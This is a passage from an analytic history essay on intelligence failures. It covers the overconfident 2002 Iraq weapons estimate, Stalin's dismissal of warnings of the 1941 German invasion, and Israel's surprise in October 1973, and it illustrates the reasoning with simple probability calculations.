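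An Iraqi denial should not have changed the estimate, because an armed Iraq would have issued one too. A failed search, however, should lower it. If an analyst is 80 per cent sure that the laboratories exist, and a search would find them half the time if they existed, then finding nothing should reduce the figure to 67 per cent. The reduction should be smaller if the analyst expects concealment, but finding nothing still can't be evidence of weapons.

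### How the inquiries explained the error

The Duelfer report, the final report of the Iraq Survey Group under Charles Duelfer, found no weapons stockpiles. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to resume chemical weapons work once UN sanctions ended. Only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt or destroy programmes. The WMD Commission concedes that even a spy among them would not have removed every doubt, but thinks the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they didn't know.

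The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a similar verdict in July 2004. Its staff interviewed more than 200 witnesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, and the committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats approved the report unanimously. The committee found that the main judgements "either overstated or were not supported by" the underlying evidence, and blamed "groupthink" among CIA analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005).

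President Bush's WMD Commission, chaired by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements (quoted by the Arms Control Association). The commission blamed poor collection and analysis, and reported that analysts universally denied changing their judgements under political pressure. However, the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

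The commission also criticised the way intelligence reached the president. The articles in his daily briefing had attention-grabbing headlines and were too short for caveats. Several days of reports on one subject could look like accumulating evidence even if they all came from the same source. But the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the assessments, according to its statement quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

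Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found no deliberate distortion, but it criticised officials for leaving warnings about the limits of the intelligence out of the government's public dossier. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and described an ingrained belief in government that Iraq had kept some of its weapons. British analysts had sometimes been more careful than American ones. They thought the aluminium tubes could be modified for use in centrifuges, but noted that no definitive intelligence tied the tubes to a nuclear programme.

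### Demanding what Iraq did not have

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441. The Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, required a complete declaration of its weapons programmes within 30 days, and warned of "serious consequences". Iraq declared in December that it had no such weapons. American officials were sure that it had them, so they treated the declaration as a further violation.

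The demand was harder for a disarmed country to meet than for an armed one. If Iraq had possessed 500 tons of chemical agents, it could have shown inspectors the stockpile and destroyed it in front of them. Without any, it could offer only access, witnesses and records, and the records were poor. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, Saddam ordered the weapons destroyed in the summer of 1991 without keeping documents that could prove it. Iraq did have missiles that exceeded the UN limit, and in March 2003 it was destroying them under supervision.

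However much Iraq was willing to concede, it could not give up weapons it did not have. Stronger threats could produce better access and more documents, but these helped only if the United States and Britain were willing to change their minds. Officials who were certain the weapons existed could interpret each new concession as a sign that pressure was working and that more remained hidden.

On 17 March 2003 Bush made a different demand, giving Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam could have met this demand only by giving up power and trusting others with his safety. In the same speech, Bush told Americans that the intelligence left "no doubt" that Iraq still had some of the most lethal weapons ever devised. The invasion began on 20 March.

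### What Saddam misjudged

Saddam misread his opponents as well. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a US military study that used captured records and interviews with Iraqi officials, found that he expected France and Russia to restrain the United States. He thought that if the Americans attacked anyway, they would avoid heavy casualties and stop short of Baghdad. He worried more about a coup or an uprising. His subordinates were afraid to bring him bad news. His expectations were partly based on experience. American forces had left him in power in 1991, and when he stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days but did not invade.

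Saddam also had reasons not to reveal everything about his past programmes. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that further admissions made an end to sanctions less likely, but that continued denial also kept them in place. The 1995 disclosures about biological weapons, for example, were a step towards honesty, but they convinced inspectors and American leaders that Iraq had more to hide. Saddam also struggled to control the officials who had to carry out his policy. In a talk at Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer describes disputes within the Iraqi state over what to disclose and what to deny.

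Treverton conjectures that Saddam boasted of weapons to frighten his neighbours. Iraq could also have looked guilty without wanting to, because it had lied earlier and its officials handled the truth badly. Both explanations could be true, but only Treverton's requires a bluff. An American analyst who assumed that a single, purposeful leader controlled everything Iraq did would have struggled to see either possibility.

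### Did overconfidence cause the war?

The estimate was overconfident, but a better one might not have prevented the invasion. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without changing their conclusion, because Iraq's history still made active weapons programmes the most plausible reading of the evidence. If he is right, the error changed the outcome only if the leaders were willing to invade at the level of certainty they were given but would not have invaded at the lower level the evidence supported.

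Paul Pillar, the senior US intelligence analyst for the Near East in 2003, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. Vice President Cheney had said in August 2002, more than a month before the estimate, that there was "no doubt" about Iraq's weapons. Pillar also recalls that no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq's future until a year into the war. The agencies had produced one anyway in January 2003, and it warned of a long and difficult transition after Saddam. Leaders who set that warning aside are unlikely to have trusted intelligence too much in general.

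However, the timing is not conclusive, because leaders had been receiving alarming reports, including Curveball's, since 2000, and these could have shaped their views long before October 2002. Scholars still disagree about motives. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) distinguishes a "security school", which attributes the war mainly to fear of weapons and terrorism, from a "hegemony school", which emphasises the desire to preserve American dominance. In one version of the second view, only a war could demonstrate American strength after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fearon's argument that some bargain is always better than fighting would then not apply, because the United States wanted the war itself. On this view, correcting the intelligence estimate would have removed the public justification for war, and perhaps the support of some allies, but not the motive.

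A third explanation does not require overconfidence. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a state that can invest in new weapons and a rival that may attack before they are ready. If the rival can see the investment, its threat to attack deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro apply this model to Iraq and argue that the main American motive for war was to prevent a suspected nuclear programme from shifting the balance of power.

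They were disputing an argument by the political scientist David Lake, who thinks the war shows the need for theories that include leaders' biases. In his reply on Duck of Minerva, Lake calls their article an important addition to bargaining theory, and points out that the model relies on a delay between investing in weapons and gaining strength from them, which gives the rival an opportunity to attack.

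Whether uncertainty alone is enough to lead to war depends on the alternatives. Suppose that a nuclear-armed Iraq would do the United States 1,000 units of harm, while an invasion would do 200 and would certainly prevent it. Invading then does less expected harm than doing nothing if the chance of a hidden nuclear programme is above 20 per cent. A leader who correctly puts the chance at 40 per cent should therefore attack, as will one who wrongly puts it at 90 per cent.

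Now suppose that inspectors can search for several more months, which adds a loss of 20, and that they would find an existing programme 80 per cent of the time. The United States would invade if they found one. For a leader who thinks a programme is 40 per cent likely, the average loss from waiting is 164, including the losses from programmes the inspectors miss, compared with 200 for invading now. A clean report would lower that leader's estimate to about 12 per cent, and the leader would stay at peace. A leader who started at 90 per cent would still be 64 per cent sure after a clean report and would invade anyway, so the inspections would seem pointless.

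Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, so leaders had this choice. The result also depends on how effective they thought the inspectors were. If inspectors would find a programme only half the time, invading at once is the better choice even at 40 per cent. Iraq's record of concealment encouraged doubts about the inspectors, though the international nuclear inspectors were right about the aluminium tubes before the war.

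Overconfidence is therefore most plausible as a cause of the decision not to wait. It may also have mattered more in London than in Washington. Blair's public case rested on disarmament and he needed Parliament's support, so admitting that the weapons were only probable would have hurt him politically.

### The analytic standards adopted afterwards

Congress's 2004 intelligence reform law required new standards for analysis, and the director of national intelligence issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A 2015 revision attached numbers to common phrases, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. It also bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a probability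 in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Several of these rules address specific failures in the Iraq estimate. An analyst who followed them would have had to disclose how much the estimate depended on Curveball, and that no American agency had been able to vet him, but following the rules would not have revealed that he was lying. The Defense Department also changed how it handles fabricators, and now reissues their earlier reports with a warning attached.

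Officials may have become more open about uncertainty. In 2011, for example, President Obama's advisers gave him conflicting estimates of the probability that they had found bin Laden. It is much harder to establish whether their judgements also became more accurate, because estimates written before the directive rarely included numerical probabilities that could be compared with later forecasts.

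## Why did Stalin discount the warnings of the German attack in 1941?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, less than two years after the two governments had signed a non-aggression pact. German aircraft caught the Soviet air force on the ground, and German armies encircled hundreds of thousands of soldiers. The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had received 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941, according to one count cited in Steury's (2006) review of *What Stalin Knew*, a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy. Stalin rejected largely accurate reports, unlike the American and British leaders who accepted a wrong estimate in 2003.

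### What reached Moscow

The Russian historian Meltyukhov writes in *Stalin's Lost Chance* that at least five Soviet bodies gathered intelligence. The two most relevant here were military intelligence, under General Filipp Golikov, and the foreign intelligence directorate of the state security service, under Pavel Fitin.

On 29 December 1940, 11 days after Hitler signed the plan for Operation Barbarossa, the invasion of the Soviet Union, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war and would declare it in March. Moscow asked for more detail. The attaché confirmed the report on 4 January, but his source had not seen the order and claimed that the Germans expected to defeat Britain in the spring before turning east. Meltyukhov points out that the Germans actually planned to defeat the Soviet Union before the war with Britain ended, and to complete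 preparations by about 15 May. The attaché had discovered that Hitler was preparing for war, but he had the timing and sequence wrong, and March passed without an attack.

Later reports came closer to the actual date of the attack. On 17 April an intelligence officer in Prague reported that Germany would attack in the second half of June, according to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*. His source was a senior German officer working under cover at the Skoda factories. Richard Sorge was spying for the Soviet Union from inside the German embassy in Tokyo. Global Village Space, a less reliable source, credits him with reporting on 15 May that the invasion would begin between 20 and 22 June, and later that Germany would issue no ultimatum first.

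The military build-up on the border was hard to miss. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* lists an archived report of 5 June in which Lavrenty Beria, the head of the interior ministry, told Stalin about German, Hungarian and Romanian troops near the frontier. German reconnaissance aircraft had flown deep into Soviet territory more than 200 times, and one that had to land was carrying photographic equipment. In the last days before the attack, state security officials reported that German and Italian embassy staff were leaving urgently, and a telegram from Sofia warned of a possible clash on 21 or 22 June.

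Warnings also came from governments that had good reason to want the Soviet Union in the war. British prime minister Winston Churchill sent one in 1941 based on solid intelligence, and Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew* notes that the United States passed on warnings too.

The count of 87 makes this evidence look clearer than it was. Meltyukhov argues that editors have tended to publish the reports that later events confirmed, and that even these often contradict one another. Some of Sorge's information was German disinformation he had picked up at the embassy. Steury thinks Stalin's intelligence services served him well, but he faults Murphy for accepting too many reports as warnings. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, weren't necessarily related to an invasion. It is hard to say how much the reports as a whole should have alarmed Stalin without knowing how many reassuring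 ones he received.

### Stalin's assumptions

Stalin's first assumption was that Hitler would not start a war with the Soviet Union while he was still fighting Britain. Gabriel Gorodetsky shows in *Grand Delusion*, using Soviet and Western archives, that Stalin deduced this from the folly of a two-front war instead of relying on agents in the field (Haslam 2000, *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*). The deduction was reasonable, but it depended on Hitler sharing Stalin's view of the risks. Hitler expected to win in the east so quickly that he would hardly have to fight on two fronts.

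Stalin also assumed that Britain was trying to draw him into the war. The grounds for this suspicion included Britain's refusal to commit to a defence pact, its support for Finland in the Winter War, and its plans to bomb the Soviet oilfields at Baku, according to a 2013 review of Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*. British diplomats sometimes did try to deceive him. After Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain in May 1941, they played on Soviet fears that Britain and Germany would make peace, according to another review of the book (Anderson, 2000).

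Finally, Stalin expected an ultimatum. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, German deception had helped persuade Soviet leaders that Hitler would demand territorial and political concessions before attacking. In Schelling's terms, Stalin expected coercion when Hitler was preparing to use brute force. Stalin seems to have been willing to make concessions. According to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, the German ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, reported in May that Stalin had taken over as head of government to avert a war. But Hitler had no demand to make, so how much Stalin would have conceded made no difference.

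Together, these assumptions allowed Stalin to explain away almost any sign of an attack. The table reconstructs how he could have done so for the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Explanation that required no surprise attack |
|---|---|
| German troops gather near the border | Hitler is preparing to demand concessions |
| Britain warns of an invasion | Britain wants to provoke a war between Germany and the Soviet Union |
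| An agent names a date | Someone has fed the agent disinformation |
| The date passes quietly | The agent was wrong, so his next report deserves less trust |
| Germany makes no demands | The crisis has not yet begun |

The absence of German demands was the most dangerous evidence, because Stalin could take it as a sign that he still had time, and only the attack itself could prove him wrong. It should not have reassured anyone, since Hitler would also make no demands before a surprise attack.

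A calculation shows how much depended on these explanations. A leader might at first put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, then learn of a huge build-up on the border, which an attacker would certainly need. If he thinks a rival who only wanted concessions would be 90 per cent likely to build up its forces in the same way, his estimate should rise only to 11 per cent. If he thinks such a rival would be only 10 per cent likely to do so, it should rise to 53 per cent. Leaders with the same evidence can therefore reason correctly and still reach very different estimates, because they began with different assumptions about how likely a build-up is when no attack is planned.

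### Golikov and Beria

Stalin's subordinates knew what he believed. Ivan Proskurov, Golikov's predecessor as head of military intelligence, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. He lost the post in 1940 and was shot in October 1941. Steury writes that Golikov prospered while suppressing or altering reports that did not fit Stalin's preconceptions.

In a survey on 20 March 1941, Golikov described German preparations in some detail, but concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it. He advised treating reports of an inevitable war that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence. An official who followed this rule would set aside reports that contradicted Stalin and keep those that supported him. Meltyukhov is more sympathetic to Golikov's service, pointing out that its officers did not have hindsight and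 that reports of talks between Britain and Germany seemed to support Golikov's conclusion.

Other officials also combined accurate facts with reassuring predictions. Anderson recounts that on 2 June Beria gave Stalin a very detailed description of where German forces stood, but predicted that if Germany did want to attack, it would probably be because it had reached an agreement with Britain. Britain and Germany were still at war, so this prediction gave Stalin another reason to wait.

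Stalin had already concluded that Germany was not about to attack, and the people who supplied his intelligence adapted their judgements to that conclusion. He could then take their agreement as independent support, although much of it only repeated his own view.

### The June note and the alert order

By mid-June, Soviet leaders were publicly denying any danger. On 14 June the newspapers printed a statement in which TASS, the state news agency, declared that Germany was keeping to the pact as faithfully as the Soviet Union was (TASS, *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear*, 1941).

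Two days later, state security's Berlin office reported that Hitler had made the final decision to attack on 22 June. Fitin (2015) recalls in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a translation of his 1970 memoirs, that Stalin summoned him and the state security chief, Vsevolod Merkulov, to the Kremlin on 17 June. Their report was on Stalin's desk. Stalin asked what kind of man the source was, and Fitin described an anti-Nazi German who worked in the air ministry, was very well informed, and had given them no reason to doubt him. After a long pause, Stalin answered, "Disinformation! You are free to go."

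An interviewee in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* recalls that Stalin also wrote obscenities on a report from about this time and called the agent a "disinformer". Fitin was writing almost 30 years later, for an anniversary of the intelligence service, so hindsight may have sharpened his memory of the exact date in the message. He also admits that he and Merkulov went straight back to their office and telegraphed Berlin to verify the report. They had just vouched for the source, but Stalin's reaction had made them doubt him. No answer arrived before the invasion.

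On 21 June Stalin finally allowed the army to bring its border forces to combat readiness. That evening a German soldier, Alfred Liskov, swam across the River Bug and told Soviet border guards that the attack would come at dawn. The directive that the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, sent in the early hours of 22 June warned of a possible surprise attack and ordered full readiness, but it told troops not to respond to provocations because Stalin was still trying to avoid giving Germany an excuse for war. Commanders had only a few hours to carry it out.

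### Deception, fear and terror

*Codeword Barbarossa* (Whaley, 1973) attributes the surprise to a German deception campaign. From February 1941, the German high command made sham preparations to invade Britain from France and Norway, according to Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived*. Murphy reprints two letters, of uncertain authenticity, in which Hitler assured Stalin that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombing and gave his word of honour that Germany would not attack. The deception gave Stalin good reason to doubt the warnings, but less reason to be certain they were false. A leader who knows he is being fed false reports should consider that the reassuring ones may be false too. Instead, according to Weapons and Warfare, Stalin called whatever he chose not to believe "disinformation".

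A second explanation is that Stalin feared provoking the war he hoped to avoid. The Red Army was still recovering from his purge of its officers, and he obstructed Timoshenko and the chief of staff, Georgy Zhukov, when they tried to mobilise and deploy it fully. Fear of provocation could justify waiting even if the chance of attack was above 5 per cent, the threshold for mobilising in the earlier example. But it could not justify waiting if Stalin thought an attack was almost certain, because he would then have had little to lose by provoking one. Fear therefore explains his inaction best if he was also confident that Hitler had not decided on war. It probably strengthened that confidence, since he had reason to hope for an ultimatum, which would have given his unprepared country time to negotiate.

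A third explanation is the terror in the intelligence services. Fitin writes that the government recalled almost all the heads of his service's foreign stations in 1938 and 1939 and persecuted many of them. He joined the service in October 1938 and was running it by the following May. Haslam adds that Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940. Terror also helps to explain why Golikov and Beria told Stalin what he wanted to hear. Warnings still reached Stalin, and Fitin delivered one in person. The terror did more damage by leaving hardly anyone who dared to argue with him about what the warnings meant.

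Gorodetsky combines several of these explanations. He considers Stalin's policy rational, given ambiguous intelligence and poor alternatives, though he blames Stalin for the army's lack of preparation. Haslam objects that a rational leader wouldn't have executed his best intelligence officers as war approached. Anderson points out that Stalin had more freedom than Gorodetsky allows, because one of the main obstacles to better relations with Britain was a Soviet demand that it recognise the annexation of the Baltic states.

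Some writers, including Meltyukhov, argue that Stalin was planning an attack of his own. Myakota and Kudryashov (2025), in *Soviet Plans for a Response to Germany's Military Preparations*, dispute this because the general staff's plans from the spring of 1941 were working drafts that the government never turned into orders. Even if Meltyukhov is right, such a plan would not explain why Stalin expected Hitler to wait for the Soviet attack.

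Stalin was overconfident in his own estimate of how Hitler would reason, not in his intelligence services. He had abundant reports but distrusted the people who sent them, and he was so sure of his estimate that he used it to decide which reports were true. The evidence fits a mixture of this overconfidence and fear better than either alone. Nobody can now tell how much each contributed because, as Steury observes, the dispute is about what Stalin believed, and his actions are compatible with more than one answer.

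### The German underestimate

Hitler and his generals made the opposite error, starting a war that they expected to last only 11 to 14 weeks, including a three-week pause to resupply. They planned to destroy the Soviet armies west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers and then occupy as much of the country as they needed, according to Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*.

The German plan depended on intelligence estimates that were badly wrong. German intelligence put the Red Army at 2 million men, when it had more than 5 million, and judged that the Soviets lacked the reserves to replace the armies near the frontier. Analysts also overestimated the number of units in the western districts by 30 to 50 per cent. The Germans therefore thought their first attack could destroy a larger share of the Red Army than was actually within reach.

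On 3 July Franz Halder, the chief of the German general staff, wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say the campaign had been won within 14 days. On 11 August he admitted that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. He wrote that the new divisions were poorly equipped by German standards, but "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen". Megargee cautions that Halder edited his diary heavily after the war.

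Halder's figures reflect two mistakes. By 1 August the Soviet Union had 401 divisions, after raising 144 new ones and losing 46, so it must have started the war with about 303. German intelligence had therefore failed to uncover roughly 100 divisions that already existed. It also failed to predict that the Soviet Union would add almost 100 more, net of losses, in under six weeks. A better count in June would have corrected only the first mistake, unless it had also led the Germans to ask how quickly the Soviet government could raise more divisions.

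The German generals underestimated the Red Army partly because they had poor access to Soviet secrets. Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* quotes a German description of the Soviet high command, according to which the top commander "probably" had a general staff, with "details" unknown. So the generals' confidence can't have come from good information about the Red Army. Megargee attributes it to their quick victory over France, the Red Army's poor start against Finland, and a racist belief that the Soviet state was a rotten structure that would collapse after one good blow. They disregarded how quickly Soviet officers had learned from their mistakes in Finland. According to Meltyukhov, Hitler, like Stalin, received mainly reports that agreed with him, and Hitler's portrayed the Soviet Union as a colossus with feet of clay.

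Soviet intelligence overestimated German strength. At the end of 1938 it credited the German army with 7,300 tanks, but the army had only 3,474 when it invaded Poland eight months later. This overestimate gave Stalin more reason to avoid a confrontation. Hitler, however, underestimated Soviet strength and thought an attack would be easy. Moscow tried to correct the German view by showing a German delegation its aircraft factories in April 1941. In May and June it also spread rumours that it would bomb Berlin if Germany attacked, but neither effort deterred Hitler.

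Because they expected a short war, the Germans also had little margin for error. They had barely enough men, equipment and ammunition for their planned campaign, and their objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres away. In the first month they lost the use of 25 to 30 per cent of their transport vehicles. On 1 September Hitler approved an assessment accepting that the war might continue into 1942.

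A more accurate estimate might have changed these preparations without preventing the invasion. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustav Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks. He added that knowing this would have made the decision harder, but he would still have invaded. The remark is weak evidence by itself, because he had reason to sound resolute in front of an ally. However, it fits his long-standing aim of conquering an empire in eastern Europe, which did not depend on how many divisions the Soviets had. Ideology therefore better explains the decision to attack, while overconfidence in a poor estimate better explains why Germany prepared for a campaign of about three months. The same ideology also strongly influenced that estimate.

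## Why was Israel surprised in October 1973, and again in October 2023?

Unlike Stalin, who distrusted the people who brought him secrets, Israel's leaders in 1973 trusted their intelligence officers, especially when they promised that a warning of war would come in time. Israel also had an agent close to the Egyptian president. It was still surprised on 6 October 1973, the fast day of Yom Kippur, when Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers in the war that followed. It was surprised again on 7 October 2023, although it had a copy of Hamas's plan. Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

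### The Conception

In 1973 military intelligence was the only body in Israel that produced estimates for the government. Its analysts worked from an assumption that became known as "the Conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, it had two parts: Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. An analyst who accepted both parts could rule out a major war on either front as long as Egypt lacked that air power.

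The assumption was based on genuine Egyptian secrets. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a confidant of his successor, Anwar Sadat, was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The historian Ahron Bregman, who published some of the documents Marwan handed over, writes in *Israel's Wars 1947-1993* that they became the foundation of the Conception. Prime Minister Golda Meir valued the source highly. According to The Jerusalem Post, after the Mossad's chief, Zvi Zamir, told her in October 1971 what Marwan had revealed about Sadat's strategy, she told Zamir that he and his team would one day get a prize.

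But the documents could only show what Egypt's leaders thought when they wrote them. By late 1972 Sadat had decided to fight with the weapons he had. His army would cross the canal and hold a strip of the Sinai under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, a plan that did not require long-range bombers. According to The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), he aimed to undermine Israel's idea of its own security and create momentum toward a new reality. The Conception may have been right about a war to defeat Israel, but Sadat was preparing a smaller one. The Agranat Commission found that the Conception had become obsolete in practice and that analysts clung to it anyway.

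*Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) recounts that American analysts considered the possibility that Sadat would start a war he knew he would lose militarily. They had the right hypothesis but still made the same mistake of judging that he would not attack.

### The promise of a warning

Israel relied on reservists, so its small regular army would have to hold the fronts until they arrived. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, assured the army that he could warn of an all-out war early enough for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for the regular forces alone to stop a simultaneous Egyptian and Syrian attack.

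Much of the confidence in this promise came from secret listening devices on the Egyptian side of the canal, called the "special means of collection". One account quoted in Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* describes battery-powered taps on buried telephone and telex cables. The taps could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the machines stood. In May 1973 a large Egyptian exercise led Israel to prepare for war, and the devices helped show it was only an exercise. Senior officials concluded that the devices would give them at least 48 hours' notice of a real attack. They inferred too much from one success, because the devices had correctly indicated that no attack was coming but had never had to detect one.

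Waiting seems safe to leaders who expect a warning before an attack. In the earlier example, a call-up costs 5 units and prevents 100 units of damage. If the chance of attack is 10 per cent and leaders are 95 per cent sure that a warning will arrive in time, the expected loss from waiting is just under 1 unit, including the cost of a later call-up, so they should keep the reserves at home. If the warning would arrive in time only half the time, the expected loss is 5.25 units, which is more than the cost of calling up the reserves now, so they should mobilise at once. Leaders can therefore judge the danger of war correctly and still prepare too little, because they are too sure that a warning will come in time.

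Uri Bar-Joseph, a University of Haifa political scientist who has studied the 1973 failure for years, told Israel Hayom that the main cause of the surprise was the leaders' certainty that they would have at least 48 hours' warning. He gives less weight to arrogance or complacency.

### The first week of October

On 1 October the Egyptian army began another exercise, this time to hide its preparations for an attack. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, gave papers on Egypt's war preparations to his superior that day and again on 3 October. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports from declassified testimony that another officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. The forces facing Israel were larger than ever before, but analysts explained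 the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as part of the exercise.

On the night of 4 October the Soviet Union hurriedly evacuated its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria. Zeira admitted that this was the most serious sign yet, but said, "I don't see the Egyptians and the Syrians attacking us." The Agranat Commission dates the first doubts within military intelligence to the next morning, but military intelligence's summary still put the probability of war at "low", or "lower than low". Those terms were too vague to compare with the probability at which mobilising became worthwhile.

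### Were the listening devices running?

At a meeting on the morning of Friday, 5 October, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. Zeira replied that it was "totally quiet".

The devices had in fact been off for most of the week because Zeira had refused to activate them. In the summer the Egyptians had apparently found some other Israeli equipment, and from June military intelligence ran the devices only occasionally to avoid losing them. In the first days of October, several of Zeira's subordinates asked him to switch them on, and one reminded him that they existed for this kind of emergency. Zeira feared exposing them and, according to Bar-Joseph, was convinced there would be no war. His confidence in the estimate thus kept him from using the best means of checking it, much as the CIA in 2002 declined to obtain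 rocket specifications that would have corrected its judgement about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

His superiors did not know this. The chief of staff, David Elazar, testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, told the commission that he had been "completely certain" they were running all the time. According to Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), this misunderstanding is the missing explanation for why Israel mobilised late despite having so much information.

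What happened on the Thursday night before the war is still disputed. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit responsible for the listening devices, says that Zeira approved only a technical check, which ended by six on Friday morning. Zeira says he has a document proving that the devices ran for more than nine hours, until 11 a.m., and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis supports him, citing a telegram from the operator that listed the lines and the little information they had produced. Neither account excuses Zeira for the days before Thursday, when his superiors wrongly believed that the devices were in use.

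Whether listening earlier would have helped is less clear. Kipnis says the Egyptians knew Israel was eavesdropping and sent the order to attack by hand, in paper envelopes. On 4 October, at least 93 per cent of Egyptian officers still did not know they were about to go to war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for collecting signals on the Egyptian front, thinks the devices would have added nothing important.

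Suppose an official puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. If the devices are running and would detect preparations 90 per cent of the time, silence should lower the figure to about 1 per cent. If they would detect a well-hidden attack only 20 per cent of the time, silence should lower it to about 8 per cent, and if they are off, it should stay at 10. The mistaken belief that the devices were on and the exaggerated view of what they could hear both made silence seem more reassuring than it was, and correcting only one of these mistakes might not have been enough. Shapira's doubts therefore weaken the case that the devices would have given a warning, but not Bar-Joseph's point that misplaced faith in them reassured the leaders.

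### Marwan's last message

According to testimony by Zamir's assistant, reported by Israel National News, Marwan told his handler on the night of 4 October that war was about to break out. The warning did not reach Meir. Zamir flew to London to meet Marwan, and at 3.50 a.m. on Saturday, 6 October, a telephone call woke Meir with the news that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Marwan put the chance of war at 99 per cent, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, leaving 1 per cent for the possibility that Sadat would change his mind.

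His message moved the Israeli estimate from "low probability" to near certainty, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, and the army began to call up the reserves. Israeli commanders expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at about 2 p.m. They had roughly ten hours' notice, about a fifth of what they had counted on.

Bregman claims that Marwan had become a double agent and that Sadat sent him to London to mislead Israel about the hour of the attack. The four-hour error disrupted the deployment of Israel's forces along the canal. But Marwan also gave Zamir detailed war plans and set off the mobilisation, so Egypt would have given up a lot for four hours of confusion. The error is better evidence that Marwan's information was out of date than that he was working for Sadat.

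The Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, and an extensive one by Friday morning even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. It recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. It cleared Dayan of direct personal responsibility because he had followed his generals' advice, and praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on Saturday.

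### Could the analysts have known?

Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* rejects the commission's account. It argues that the Conception was a flexible working assumption of the kind every analyst needs, and that the commission portrayed it as a dogma so that it could blame intelligence officers. It also accuses commission member Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, of a conflict of interest, because he had asked Meir's confidants about a cabinet post hours before agreeing to join the commission.

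The signals were ambiguous at the time because an army moves troops, bridging equipment and ammunition to the front whether it is about to attack or only rehearsing, and Egypt had done this before without attacking. An American postmortem of December 1973 described the evidence as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" but not conclusive, according to Penney. Alerts also took reservists away from their jobs, and an official who called for another after the false alarm in May risked being wrong twice in five months, with an election only weeks away.

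Kipnis puts more of the blame on politics. He argues that Dayan, with Meir's support, expected Sadat to wait for a secret diplomatic process, and that this belief influenced them more than anything Zeira told them. If so, they were overconfident in their own estimate, as Stalin was in his.

These arguments are a good defence of an analyst who thought on 1 October that war was unlikely, but a weaker one of Zeira, who told his superiors that war was improbable while leaving the devices off and letting them believe they were on. A study summarised by The Wilson Quarterly (2014) suggests that he had little tolerance for ambiguity, although Bar-Joseph thinks his motives will probably never be fully explained.

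### The devil's advocate unit

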